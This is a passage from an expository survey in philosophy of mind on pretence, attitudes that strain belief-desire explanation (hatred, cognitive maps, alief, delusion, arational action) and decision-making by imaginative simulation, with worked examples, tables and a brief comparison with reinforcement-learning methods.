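Chasid's objection is about imaginings that simply come to mind. You might find yourself imagining that the dice on the table are chatting, or that a week in Fiji is only five days long. No game or novel is involved, so the best candidate for a matching judgement is that these things are possible but not actual. Chasid argues that the thought is unlike a judgement because you would not worry about being mistaken, you had no reasons for it, and it does not push you to revise your other beliefs. You could easily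 tell someone what you had imagined, but if they asked what you had just judged, you would have nothing to report. Chasid thinks that one class of exceptions like this is enough to defeat the reduction, and also argues that the reduction fails for our responses to fiction.

Even if Chasid is right, Langland-Hassan's explanation of the mud pie could still hold, since thoughts about chatting dice do not usually lead anyone to act. But spontaneous imaginings may matter at an earlier stage of pretence. Presumably one of the improvisers thought of the pterodactyl before it was part of the scene, when it was not yet true in the scene that there was a pterodactyl for her to have a belief about. So beliefs about the game might explain what pretenders do, while their ideas come from something freer than belief.

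### The mud pie

A child who is completely absorbed in serving a mud pie may cut a slice, lift it to his lips, chew the air and say it is delicious, but he won't eat it. An account of pretence has to explain both why he lifts the mud and why he doesn't eat it.

| Account | Why he lifts the mud | Why he does not eat it | What it adds to belief and desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman | He imagines a pie and wishes to eat it | The imagining alone does not explain this | Imagining with the motivating role of belief |
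| Nichols and Stich | He believes he would eat it if it were a pie, and wants to behave similarly | Similar behaviour is enough, and he does not want to eat mud | Imagining, which acts only through beliefs |
| O’Brien | He wants to act out what he imagines, and lets the mud stand for a pie | He believes that it is mud | Imagining, which needs beliefs about the surroundings |
| Currie and Ravenscroft; Doggett and Egan | He imagines a pie and i-desires to eat it | Chewing the air makes it fictional that he eats | Imagining and desire-like imagining |
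| Schellenberg | He wants to make it true in the fiction that he eats a pie | He has a background belief that it is mud | States between imagining and belief |
| Van Leeuwen | An image of a pie, combined with the mud he sees, guides his hand | His belief that it is mud can stop the action | Imagery that mixes with perception |
| Langland-Hassan | He believes that it is a pie in the game, and wants to play | He believes that it is really mud | Nothing |
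| "Proustian" model | Lifting it and chewing the air feels like the right way to play | Eating it does not feel right | A feeling that endorses an imagined action |

Liao and Doggett's suggestion about attention could be added to several of these accounts. It would explain, without positing another mental state, why the child is not thinking about the mud.

Velleman's claim fits this case least well. If imagining a pie moved the child in every way that believing would, he would take a bite. To explain why he doesn't, Velleman would need to say that the child's belief about the mud overrides what he imagines, but then imagining and believing do not have the same role. The other accounts are all compatible with the child still believing that it is mud, and most of them require it. So imagining can plausibly help to move someone who has no belief with the same content, but pretence provides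 no clear case in which it does so without the help of any beliefs.

But believing that it is mud is not enough to stop him. Kind has seen children playing "biting monsters" leave tooth marks on their parents' legs. They presumably knew that the legs were real, just as this child knows that the mud is real. The difference is that he does not want mud in his mouth, whereas they did not mind biting a leg.

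## Which states and actions do not fit the form "believes that" and "wants that"?

A belief and a desire explain why the child won't eat his mud pie. Other states and actions are harder to put in these terms. Examples include hating someone, finding one's way across town without thinking about the route in sentences, kicking a door in anger without expecting it to help, and trembling on a glass floor that one knows is solid. Defenders of belief-desire explanation have a reply in each case. Some of these replies are good, but others save the framework only by making it fit whatever the person does.

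### Hating a person and wondering where home is

If Jane hates Joan, the object of her hatred is a person, not something a "that" clause could report. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) discusses Sabine Döring's account, on which an emotion evaluates its target, so that hatred represents its target as awful.

A defender can translate the hatred into attitudes that do take a "that" clause, such as Jane's belief that Joan is awful and her desire that Joan suffer. This captures much of what Jane will do, but the translation is never complete. When Joan applies for a promotion, Jane will want her to miss it, and when Joan plans a garden party, Jane will want rain. Jane had neither desire beforehand. Her hatred looks more like a lasting source of desires than another belief or desire. Beliefs and desires can still explain what she does, provided that something else can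 explain why she has those desires.

Questions raise a similar difficulty. Someone who wonders where home is has an attitude whose content can't be true or false. In *How We Think*, Junker (2025) calls such states questioning attitudes. They presuppose ignorance, and an answer satisfies them. For adults, wondering where home is translates naturally into wanting to know where it is. But a desire to know seems to require some concept of knowledge, and Junker points out that infants and many animals show curiosity though they probably can't think about their own minds.

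### A detour

People can work out where something is without using sentences by using a cognitive map, a mental representation whose structure mirrors spatial or similar relations. Neuroscientists have found some of the cells involved. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at particular locations, and grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire when it is at any of many locations that form a regular grid. When two place cells repeatedly fire in quick succession, their joint activity represents two places as close together.

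Suppose Ana's office is 1,050 metres due east of her home, and she usually walks straight there over a bridge. One morning she finds the bridge closed. Her map includes two other crossings: a footbridge 300 metres east and 400 metres north of her home, and a tunnel 800 metres east and 600 metres south of it. She has been to both from home but has never walked from either to the office.

To find the office from the footbridge, subtract the footbridge's position from the office's:

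$$(1050,\ 0) - (300,\ 400) = (750,\ -400)$$

The office is therefore 750 metres east and 400 metres south of the footbridge. If she can walk in straight lines, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distances:

| Crossing | Home to crossing | Crossing to office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 500 m | 850 m | 1,350 m |
| Tunnel | 1,000 m | 650 m | 1,650 m |

Ana wants to get to work soon, so she takes the footbridge. She never stored the sentence "the office is south-east of the footbridge", and she doesn't need to square any numbers to find the distance between them. Her mental map stores positions, which determine the length and direction of the walk from the footbridge to the office. If her firm moves, she has to change only one position, and the distance from the office to every other place changes with it. But her route also depends on what she wants. A colleague with the same map who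 wanted a longer walk would take the tunnel.

Sentences work differently from maps. Junker gives an example with four sentences: Asha is in a café, Bengi is in a library, a park is west of the café, and the library is west of the park. It follows that Bengi is west of Asha, but the thinker has to work this out in several steps, holding each one in mind, and might make a mistake. On a map with everything marked, the thinker can see the answer. Sentences also let people hold inconsistent beliefs, such as that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. On a map, moving a marker also changes its distances from the other markers.

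Some things are hard to represent on a map. One is the fact that someone, somewhere, is drinking coffee, because a marker has to go in a particular place. Another is a conditional instruction such as "If the footbridge is icy, take the tunnel." To represent these, Ana needs something more like a sentence. People can combine maps and sentences. A metro passenger may know in words that crossing a zone boundary raises the fare, see on her map that her journey crosses one, and conclude that she will pay more.

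People may also use maps for things other than places. In experiments that Junker cites, Park and colleagues had people learn how competent and popular various individuals were. Reaction times varied with the distance between two individuals on a map with those two dimensions, and activity in brain areas with grid cells showed a grid-like pattern. Junker conjectures that someone planning a weekend might map activities by how long they take and how enjoyable they are.

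### Did Ana reason?

Ana reached a conclusion about what to do, as people usually do when they reason. Paul Boghossian and John Broome defend different versions of a standard account on which reasoning means applying rules to propositional attitudes. For example, someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, ought to believe *q*. Junker accepts that people also reason with cognitive maps and that those maps lack propositional structure, so he concludes that following such rules is only one form of reasoning.

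He relies instead on conditions that most accounts of reasoning share. The conclusion has to respond to the content of earlier states, and the step to it has to be sensitive to rational norms. Some philosophers add that the thinker must take the earlier states to support the conclusion. The thought of salt brings pepper to mind only because the two go together, so this isn't reasoning. But Ana starts with a question about how to get to the office and searches until she finds an answer. Her answer is good because of where the footbridge and the office are, not because of the meaning of a word like "if".

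Junker discusses Aguilera, who treats route planning as ordinary means-end reasoning: I intend to get from A to B, to do so I must follow the map, so I will follow it. Junker replies that any other means could take the map's place in this argument, so it is an example of reasoning about a map rather than with one.

Junker cites research on replay, in which the brain reactivates patterns from past journeys, as evidence of sensitivity to rational norms. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that the brain was most likely to replay the sequences that would most improve upcoming choices. Junker says only that similar regulation plausibly extends to reasoning. His case for the last condition is weaker. He suggests that a feeling of fluency or confidence can amount to taking a conclusion to have support. But "pepper" comes to mind fluently after "salt", so such a feeling doesn't show that the thinker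 appreciates any support. He leaves open whether reasoning needs this condition, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

If Junker is right, we need a wider theory of reasoning, but Ana may still have had a belief about means. Junker himself gives the traveller's final state the content "this route gets me from A to B". That, together with a desire to arrive, is an ordinary reason for taking the footbridge.

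### Content and format

A "that" clause can report what someone believes without describing how her mind stores the belief. In *Imagination and Action*, Van Leeuwen separates a person's attitude, such as believing or imagining, from the representation and from its content. Someone who walks to the bathroom in the dark uses a mental image to steer around an armchair, and that image is part of a belief. Someone who pets an imaginary cat also uses a mental image to place a hand, but that image is part of an imagining.

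This answers the objection that images and maps can't be part of what people believe. But format still matters to action. As Van Leeuwen notes, nobody reaches for a cup by forming the belief that it is eight inches away, then seven, then six. A belief and a desire explain why someone reaches for the cup, while vision, or a mental image if they can't see it, guides their hand.

Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be). The proposition that it is raining is the set of worlds in which it is raining. The worlds whose layout matches Ana's map also form a set, so on this view the map has propositional content, as a sentence does.

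One difficulty is that a sentence is normally either true or false, while a map can be more or less accurate. If the footbridge is 390 metres north of Ana's home, the actual world is outside the set, just as it would be if her map put the footbridge in another city. A defender can fix this by allowing a margin of error, or by measuring how far the actual world is from the nearest world in the set.

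A more serious problem is that the claim "beliefs have propositional content" now rules out very little, since it is true of any state that represents the world as being one way rather than another. The view also leaves out differences that affect behaviour. Bengi is west of Asha in every world where Junker's four sentences are true, so their combined content already includes that conclusion. But a person may need a minute to work it out, or may get it wrong, and to predict this we need to know whether she is using sentences or a map.

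### Tearing up a photograph

A woman tears up a photograph of a former friend in anger, though she doesn't think this will hurt the friend or improve anything. In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse called actions of this kind arational. Her examples include kicking a door in anger, jumping for joy, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. People do these things intentionally and wouldn't do them without the emotion, but they don't do them because they believe the action is a means to something. Hursthouse allowed that the woman wants to tear up the photograph, but denied that the woman must also believe that doing so will express her anger or give her pleasure. Hursthouse did accept the usual belief-desire account of someone who runs from a bull.

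According to Scarantino and Nielsen, Michael Smith replied that Hursthouse had overlooked a belief. The widower wants to roll around in the clothes, and he believes that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Seemingly, anyone who does something intentionally because he wants to must have this belief, so the reply makes the framework true of these actions almost by definition. For the same reason, the belief predicts very little. If Steve thought the store had sold out of bananas, he would look elsewhere, but the widower's belief isn't about a separate means that he could replace. Smith saw the problem and called the bare explanation "distinctly unsatisfying". He added that grief disposes people to have such desires, and also to cry and to dwell on memories. This yields predictions, but they come from what we know about grief.

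Peter Goldie looked for a more informative desire. He thinks that when Jane scratches out the eyes in a picture of Joan, she really wants to scratch out Joan's eyes. Since she won't do that, she only wishes for it and imagines satisfying the desire. This explains why she chooses a picture of Joan and scratches out the eyes in particular. But it doesn't explain why she acts, because she could imagine the attack and do nothing. It also doesn't help explain why someone kicks a table, and Goldie conceded that Hursthouse's explanation may be right in that case.

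Scarantino and Nielsen object that the same belief and desire could cause an unemotional version of the same action. A man with a fetish for his dead wife's clothes might roll around in them without any grief. This shows that the belief and desire are not enough to make the action an expression of grief, but the grieving man might still act on them. Another of their cases, taken from DeLancey, is harder for a belief-desire account to answer. A man enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter keeps shooting it long after it is dead. If he shot it because he wanted to kill it, he should have stopped when he saw that it was dead. A defender of the account can say that he wanted to keep shooting, but if the only evidence for that desire is the extra shots, we could attribute it to him however many he fired.

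Scarantino and Nielsen treat an emotion as a tendency to pursue a certain goal ahead of others. Some arational actions serve that goal directly. Others are like the displaced behaviour of animals whose motives conflict or are blocked. If attacking a photograph is displaced behaviour, we would expect people to do it mainly when they can't, or won't, attack the person pictured. That prediction could be false, so the account tells us more than an explanation that cites only the belief that one can tear up a photograph by tearing it up.

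### Basic movements and habits

McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, thinks that many ordinary actions involve no belief about means. Someone who wants to flex a finger just flexes it, without believing that contracting certain forearm muscles would be a good way to do so. People chew and swallow without comparing this with other ways of getting food into the stomach. Even using an umbrella involves basic movements of this kind.

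Defenders can reply that the belief need not be about muscles. *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) gives a version of the account in which a desire combines with a belief that some movement the agent "can just do" has a suitable chance of bringing about what she wants. If all she wants is to flex her finger, this belief amounts to little more than the belief that she can. But it still affects what she does, since she probably won't try if she wrongly believes that a splint is holding the finger still.

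McGinn also argues that someone can act without the relevant desire. Suppose someone applies to medical school because she has grown up believing that medicine is her calling, though it is really opera. She believes that she wants a medical career, but she doesn't. As McGinn recognises, she can be said to desire it in a broad sense, because she views medicine favourably. This keeps the belief-desire explanation true, but it hides a difference between her and a student who really wants to be a doctor. She would probably drop the plan if someone convinced her that she was wrong about herself. To predict that, we have to say which kind of favourable attitude she has.

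Habits also get little attention in the standard account, and Pollard (2002) set out to correct this neglect in *Habits in action*. Many habits fit the account well enough. Someone making coffee may not think about each step, but she does it because she wants coffee, and if there is no milk she will use cream.

Other habits continue when they no longer serve any purpose. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) describes flying to a meeting without her wallet and borrowing cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it so that she could put the money away. We would expect someone who believed her wallet was elsewhere not to search for it, but Gendler believed this the whole time. A defender of belief-desire psychology could say she also believed the wallet was in her bag, but that belief would explain only the search. She would not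 have bet on it, and it didn't stop her from borrowing the money.

Van Leeuwen makes a similar point about the game Simon Says. Players copy the leader when they don't want to and know they shouldn't, which suggests that what they see can control their movements directly.

### The glass walkway

Gendler attributes her search for the wallet to a state she calls alief. Her best-known example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors believe it will hold them, but some are terrified. A reporter saw one woman gripping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other.

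On Gendler's account, an alief is a cluster of associated elements, typically a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. For someone on the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and an urge to retreat. Unlike a belief, an alief prepares the body to act without combining with a desire. Gendler thinks many of Velleman's examples of people acting on imagination are really cases of alief. The man who clings to the bars of a cage he knows is secure seems a good candidate.

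She rejects several simpler explanations. Visitors haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do more than hesitate, and they aren't deceiving themselves, because they readily say that the walkway is safe. She also claims that nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. This is less convincing, since people take small risks for a thrill, and even a tiny chance of falling might frighten them.

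Paul Rozin's experiments give her better evidence. He and his colleagues poured sugar into two bottles in front of people, who then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". The participants were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label, though they had put the label there themselves. In a later version, a label reading "not sodium cyanide" still put people off. It is hard to explain this by a belief that the bottle contained poison.

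*Against Alief* presents a dilemma. If aliefs can have propositional content, as Gendler allows, the features she lists don't distinguish them from beliefs, because believing that there is a tiger in one's bed also brings fear and a readiness to run. If aliefs contain only associations, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", they don't specify *what* to avoid, so they can't explain why people avoid one glass and not the other.

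That is a problem for the associative version, though perhaps looking at a particular glass is enough to direct the reaction at it. The comparison with belief is less persuasive because it leaves out how people respond to evidence. Someone who learns that the tiger is a toy stops believing that she is in danger, but the people on the Skywalk are still afraid even though they already know that the glass is solid.

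Other philosophers avoid adding a new state. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Eric Schwitzgebel describes some people as in between believing and not believing. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* applies this description to people such as those whose reactions suggest that they assume their own race is intellectually superior, whatever they sincerely say. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses the Skywalk to argue for an action-based account of belief.

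But the visitors' actions don't settle what they believe, because they walk onto the glass and also tremble. If "she half believes that it is unsafe" means only that a visitor walks and trembles, it redescribes her behaviour without explaining it. The alief account suggests a test. If the sight of the drop causes the fear, covering the glass with a carpet should calm people more than showing them an engineer's report, whereas the report should help more if the cause is doubt about the glass.

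### Delusion

A man claims that an alien replica has replaced his wife, but he keeps living with the supposed replica and doesn't try to find out what happened to his real wife. Gregory Currie has suggested that people like him only imagine their delusions and mistake this imagining for belief. This would explain why the man doesn't act as if his wife were missing. Philip Gerrans holds a related view.

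In the blog post *Imagination and delusion*, Levy objects that when people take themselves to believe something, they usually come to believe it. He also thinks imaginings readily turn into beliefs. For example, some people who claim to channel spirits may have begun by pretending. Currie therefore has to explain why the man's imagining doesn't become a belief.

Gerrans replies that the delusion takes up the mental resources the man would need to test it against his other knowledge. On his view, a thought that can't be tested this way isn't a belief. Levy answers that this seems to make deluded people more rational in one respect than everyone else, who often come to believe what they imagine. He also notes that most people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have good insight into their condition, though their thoughts preoccupy them too.

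Gerrans also argues that imagination often moves people to act. When a teenager is late home, an anxious parent may phone friends and drive around looking without really believing that the child has been in an accident. But this example weakens the case for his view of delusion. If imagining can make the parent search, the man's failure to search is not good evidence that he is only imagining. The parent's behaviour also has a simpler explanation, since even a small chance of an accident would make it worth looking.

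The man might instead have a belief that fails to guide his actions. That claim alone would fit anything he did, so a defender has to say what blocks the belief. Levy notes that deluded people may lack the feelings that would normally go with what they claim. If the man doesn't search for his wife because he isn't worried, he should start searching if the worry returns while he still thinks she is missing. Gerrans says that some patients can test their delusions under favourable therapeutic conditions or with medication. But giving up the delusion after such a test would not show that the man had only been imagining it, because people also give up beliefs that they test and find false.

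## How could a mind choose by simulating what would happen?

From the expected-utility formula we can work out which choice fits Ana's beliefs and desires, but not how she arrives at it. On the simulation view, she imagines walking to work with an umbrella and without one, and picks the walk she likes better. This takes at least five steps:

1. Something proposes options, such as carrying the umbrella or leaving it at home.
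2. A generator produces an outcome for each option, such as a wet walk or a dry one.
3. An evaluator gives each outcome a value.
4. Ana compares the values.
5. A stopping rule ends the process, and she acts on the option that is ahead.

To simulate what an option would lead to, a mind needs a starting point. *Deliberative Imagination* (Vogt, 2026) describes someone who imagines, after a day of rain, that there are frogs on her dark patio, and so steps out carefully. She is imagining how things are now rather than how they will turn out. If she gets the present wrong, every outcome she then imagines will be based on that mistake.

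The stopping rule has to determine both how many outcomes to imagine and how far to follow each one. Vogt mentions a person with toothache who shudders when she imagines going to the dentist. She probably won't enjoy the visit, but she shouldn't conclude that she is better off at home. Perhaps she imagined only as far as the dentist's chair, and not the following week, when her tooth no longer hurts.

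### Three imagined mornings

If Ana imagines only one morning without the umbrella, her choice depends on whether she happens to picture rain. She can do better by imagining several mornings and taking the average:

$$V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U(o_i)$$

Here *V(a)* is her estimate of how good option *a* is, *n* is the number of outcomes she imagines for it, and *U(o_i)* is the utility of the *i*-th outcome. The estimate is reliable only if the generator produces each kind of outcome about as often as it would really happen.

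Suppose Ana imagines three mornings, and it rains only on the second. As before, carrying the umbrella counts as a loss of 1 for her, and getting wet counts as a loss of 5.

| Imagined morning | Leave the umbrella | Carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | −1 |
| Rain | −5 | −1 |
| Dry | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1.67 | −1 |

She carries the umbrella without ever using the number 0.4, the probability of rain. That probability affects her choice only through how often her generator produces a wet morning, so she could choose sensibly without being able to say how likely rain is.

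If she imagined hundreds of mornings, her estimate for leaving the umbrella behind would settle near its expected utility of −2. With three mornings, the estimate can only be 0, −1.67, −3.33 or −5. None of these equals −2, but all except 0 are worse than −1, so they still lead her to the right choice, which is to take the umbrella. She leaves it behind only if all three imagined mornings are dry, which would happen about one time in five.

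Imagining more mornings reduces the effect of chance on her estimate, but it doesn't correct for an inaccurate generator. Suppose hers produces rain one time in ten, when it really rains four times in ten. Her estimate for leaving the umbrella will then settle near −0.5, and the more mornings she imagines, the more consistently she will make the wrong choice.

Some people also imagine an unlikely outcome on purpose. In Vogt's example, someone who has to tell a person with a heart condition about a deadly accident imagines her needing medical help, because that is the outcome he most needs to prepare for, even though it isn't the likeliest. This is sensible preparation, but suppose he then decides whether to tell her at all by taking a plain average of three imagined conversations. If one of them ends in a medical emergency, he is treating the emergency as though it had a one in three chance.

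### Options that never come up

Suppose Ana would do better to wear her good coat and leave the umbrella at home, but wearing the coat doesn't occur to her. She could imagine a thousand mornings for each of the two options she is considering and never discover that a third is better.

McGinn, in *On Imagination, Belief, and Action*, holds that choosing is selecting among imagined possibilities. If he is right, nobody can choose an option they haven't imagined. He uses "imagine" broadly, so Ana wouldn't need to picture the coat, but she would have to think of wearing it in some way. The expected-utility formula has the same gap, since it ranks only the actions we list and doesn't explain where the list comes from.

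People also leave out options because they wrongly think them impossible. Vogt suggests that someone who dislikes every option should take this as a reason to check for such mistakes, or to adjust her goals so that other actions become available. In Vogt's example, nobody in antiquity could decide to fly, but people could imagine flying and like what they imagined, which may prompt the inventions that make it possible. So under a good stopping rule, a person sometimes looks for more options even when one existing option seems better than the others.

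Other omissions are harmless or even admirable. Ana doesn't consider stealing her neighbour's umbrella, and considering it wouldn't improve her decision. Vogt thinks imagination need not make an action thinkable if it is unthinkable because of values the person endorses on reflection.

### Two jobs

The best-known philosophical version of this process is Nanay's. Many critics of belief-desire psychology reject it as an account of simple actions, such as brushing one's teeth, but accept it for deliberate choices, such as choosing a career. Nanay calls deliberate choice its "last refuge" and disputes its account of such choices. He counts any choice between two actions as a decision if it involves some deliberation, from ticking a box on a questionnaire to deciding whom to marry.

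Suppose you have two job offers. One is from a prestigious university in a small town that isn't very nice, and the other is from a less prestigious university in a great city. On the belief-desire account, you compare how well each job would satisfy your desires, given what you believe about it. According to Nanay, you imagine yourself in each job. In the small town, you have excellent colleagues, do excellent research, and spend your evenings working. In the city, you go out every night to restaurants and cultural events, but your colleagues are mediocre and your students are weaker. You compare what you imagined and take the job you prefer.

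Nanay distinguishes three acts of imagination in each half of this comparison. You imagine a situation that would result from your choice, imagine the person you will be by then, and imagine being that person in that situation. He thinks all three are unreliable.

When you imagine the situation, your knowledge soon runs out. You may know how big the town is and who works in the department, but not what your house will be like, whether a particular colleague is sociable, or what you will do on Saturday nights. You have to make these details up.

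It is even harder to imagine the person you will be. If you imagine yourself as you are now, you learn how your present self would like the job, but your future self is the one who will have it. If you try to imagine your future self, you have to guess how you will change. Nanay cites research by Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues which suggests that people systematically overlook the possibility that they will change. Someone who loves going out at thirty may choose the city without considering that they might prefer to stay in at forty.

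Imagining being in the situation means imagining it from the inside, as something happening to you. Nanay says less about why this kind of imagining is unreliable, but he argues that irrelevant things around us easily affect what we imagine. His experimental case against the belief-desire account depends on this claim.

Nanay is too quick to conclude that decision-making is "extremely unlikely to yield the optimal outcome reliably", because a mistake in what you imagine matters only if it changes which option comes out ahead. If you are choosing between jobs in two places and picture too nice a house in both, you may still pick the right job. Vogt makes the related point that people can imagine well enough for everyday choices, such as whether to take the stairs or the lift to the seventh floor, or whether to have tea or coffee. Nanay also accepts that we often choose well when a decision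 concerns the near future or comes up regularly, such as where to get a decent cup of coffee.

Vogt accepts that people facing big decisions tend to misimagine their future selves, but she points out that they can imagine a choice from several points of view, including other people's and their own at the end of their lives. They can also imagine it again later, so someone who decides to study chemistry doesn't have to foresee her whole career on the first day. Reconsidering helps less when a choice is hard to reverse.

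Vogt also objects that Nanay claims only to describe how people decide, yet judges how well the process works by calling it unreliable. She is right that this brings in a standard, but his description could be accurate whatever standard we use to assess the process. Nanay wants to contrast his account with that of the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who thinks we should imagine the world after each possible choice and ask how much we would like to live in it. Nanay reads Evans as recommending a good method, whereas he himself is describing a bad one that people use.

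A more serious gap in Nanay's model is that it includes only one imagined outcome for each option. Someone who imagines winning the lottery and compares this with keeping the price of the ticket will buy the ticket every time. To account for how unlikely a win is, she has to either imagine losing far more often than winning or rely on a belief about the odds. Nanay also says little about what evaluates the imagined outcomes. He says you take the job "you prefer", but doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

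### Why valuing a future might require imagining it

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, agrees with Nanay that imagining is central to deliberation, but his argument doesn't depend on people's mistakes. He thinks feelings are the brain's main, and perhaps only, way of registering how good or bad things are. These feelings respond to what we perceive, as when we see a snake and feel afraid. When we deliberate, the outcomes we need to evaluate haven't happened, so we can't perceive them. To get a feeling about them, we have to imagine them in a perception-like way, which gives our emotional systems the kind of input they normally work on.

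Nanay illustrates the idea with a passage from the novelist Marcel Proust. The narrator, as a boy, must choose between two plays for his first visit to the theatre. He knows only their titles, so he studies each in turn and tries to get from it "a foretaste of the pleasure" the play would give him. His feelings respond to whatever he imagines, even though he has almost no information about the plays.

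Others support Sripada's claim about feelings to different degrees. Shenhav goes furthest, proposing in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that affect, or feeling, is the only form of value that drives action. He presents this as a departure from the dominant models, in which estimates of value direct our actions and feelings merely influence those estimates or result from them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a more limited view that is gaining support, on which valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, is the common currency of *intuitive* decisions. This would explain how you can weigh good colleagues against good restaurants. The view leaves room for people to make other choices by explicit reasoning.

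Carruthers contrasts two theories of valence, which affect how an evaluator could work. On one theory, an unpleasant feeling is a command about the present experience, roughly "less of this!" But when Ana imagines a wet walk and dislikes it, her present experience is the imagining, so the command would give her a reason to stop imagining the walk, not to take an umbrella. On the other theory, which Carruthers prefers, valence represents something as good or bad for the creature. This fits Sripada's argument better, because Ana's feeling can represent the walk itself as bad.

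An imagined outcome might also get its value in other ways. Vogt separates three:

- The person simply reacts. Someone imagines being married to the man who has proposed to her, and recoils.
- The person works out a value. A student who has to take a philosophy course, and has no idea which one she would enjoy, gathers information until she can imagine each course in enough detail to judge it.
- The person imagines the reaction too. Someone asks whether she would enjoy being rich or get bored, and imagines herself feeling one way or the other.

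Sripada's argument applies best when a person simply reacts to what she imagines. When she imagines her reaction too, the generator produces the evaluation as well as the scenario. If she wrongly imagines being delighted with a lottery win, the evaluator doesn't provide a separate check, because the delight was part of what she imagined.

The weakest part of Sripada's argument is the claim that feelings need perception-like input. A letter that begins "We regret to inform you" can upset someone before she has pictured anything. Sripada could reply that the words upset her by making her imagine what follows, perhaps too quickly for her to notice. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will or find it very hard, are a test of this reply, since they presumably make choices like anyone else. Either they have images they aren't aware of, or their feelings respond to something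 other than images. *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* (2025) argues that we still don't know whether some of them have unconscious imagery. It adds that if the unconscious states don't share a format with perception and conscious images, it is doubtful whether we should call them imagery. That would be a particular problem for Sripada, because he argues that the resemblance to perception sets off the feeling.

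### Where the generator might come from

Feedback from the eyes and muscles arrives too late to guide a fast movement, so the brain relies on forward models, the predictions about movement that Van Leeuwen used to explain pretence. Pezzulo's *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* argues that planning reuses the same mechanism. The brain holds back the movement but still runs the forward model, feeding each prediction into the next. A chain of short predictions can then reach much further ahead than any single movement. On Pezzulo's account, this is how a mechanic can take an engine apart in her mind before she touches it, or how someone can compare several routes home.

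One piece of evidence comes from a 1990 study in which David Rosenbaum and colleagues asked people to pick up a horizontal cylinder and place one end of it on a target. People used an awkward grip if it would let them finish in a comfortable position, so something in them anticipated the end of the movement before it began. But this doesn't show that they imagined both grips and compared them, because they might have learned which grip works from a lifetime of picking up cups and tools.

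Aronowitz and Lombrozo discuss a better example in *Learning through Simulation*. Two glasses of the same height, one wide and one thin, contain water to the same level. If you tip them at the same rate, the wide one spills first. If both are half full and the wide one is as wide as it is tall, it spills at 45 degrees, whereas a glass half as wide spills at about 63. When people are asked to say which spills first, they often get it wrong. But if they close their eyes, imagine holding the glasses, and turn their hands until the water would spill, they often get it right. So the generator can draw on information that people can't use in explicit reasoning.

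The generator can be wrong in ways that people can't detect by imagining. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a golfer who always imagines the ball landing further to the left than it really would. She can't discover the error by imagining more swings, because they will all share it. If she only takes real swings, she will see where the ball lands but not what is wrong with her predictions, so she needs to compare imagined swings with real ones.

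Chaining predictions makes such errors worse. Suppose a system expects an action to lead to one place, but it leads to another. Ordinary learning will correct that prediction, and the system will then learn what happens next in the place it actually reached. It won't correct its expectations about the place it wrongly predicted. If it later simulates several steps ahead and makes the same mistake at the first step, it will have no reliable way to continue. A machine-learning method called Hallucinated Replay addresses this by also training the system on its own mistaken predictions, so that it learns to recover from them. According to Aronowitz and Lombrozo, the method isn't better in general, but it works in some settings where similar methods struggle.

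All of this assumes that people don't simply imagine what they like. If Ana could choose whether her imagined morning was dry, imagining it wouldn't help her decide whether to take the umbrella. In *On Choosing What to Imagine*, Langland-Hassan asks how people can learn from imagining if they choose what they imagine, and looks for an answer in how their intentions interact with constraints on their imagining. The golfer shows how this might work. She chooses which swing to imagine, but her forward model determines where the imagined ball lands.

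### Planning and stored values

Ana could also choose well without imagining anything. Suppose she keeps a running score for each option and updates it every time she tries that option. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, call this model-free choice, because the agent doesn't need a model of what its actions lead to. Q-learning is a standard example. For a choice with a single step, the update is:

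$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

*Q(a)* is the stored value of option *a*, *r* is how well the option turned out this time, and *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.1, each experience moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the latest result. An agent makes a model-based choice when it instead predicts and evaluates the outcomes of its options, as it does in scenario simulation.

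If Ana had lived in a rainy city for years, her stored values would be about −1 for carrying the umbrella and −2 for leaving it, the same as the expected utilities. She would make the right choice every morning, and nobody watching could tell that she was choosing without imagining her walk.

Now suppose she moves to a city where it rains one morning in ten. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −0.5 there, so she should stop carrying it. If she plans with a model and knows about the new climate, she can stop on the first day. If she relies on stored values, leaving it at home still has a value of −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value would take about 11 mornings without the umbrella, on average, to rise above −1. But she can update it only by leaving the umbrella at home, and her stored values give her no reason to try that, so she might keep carrying it for years.

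Stored values could therefore explain habits that have outlived their purpose, and perhaps Gendler's search for a wallet she knew she didn't have. They also have advantages, since looking one up is quick and an agent that doesn't simulate can't be misled by a bad simulation.

Agents can also simulate first and act on the results later. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained repeatedly on simulated outcomes. People may do something similar. Vogt notes that someone can ask herself whether she would like to live in Paris long before anyone offers her a job there. When the offer comes, she might accept at once without imagining anything, though her answer depends on what she imagined years earlier.

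### Biscuits, coffee and cats

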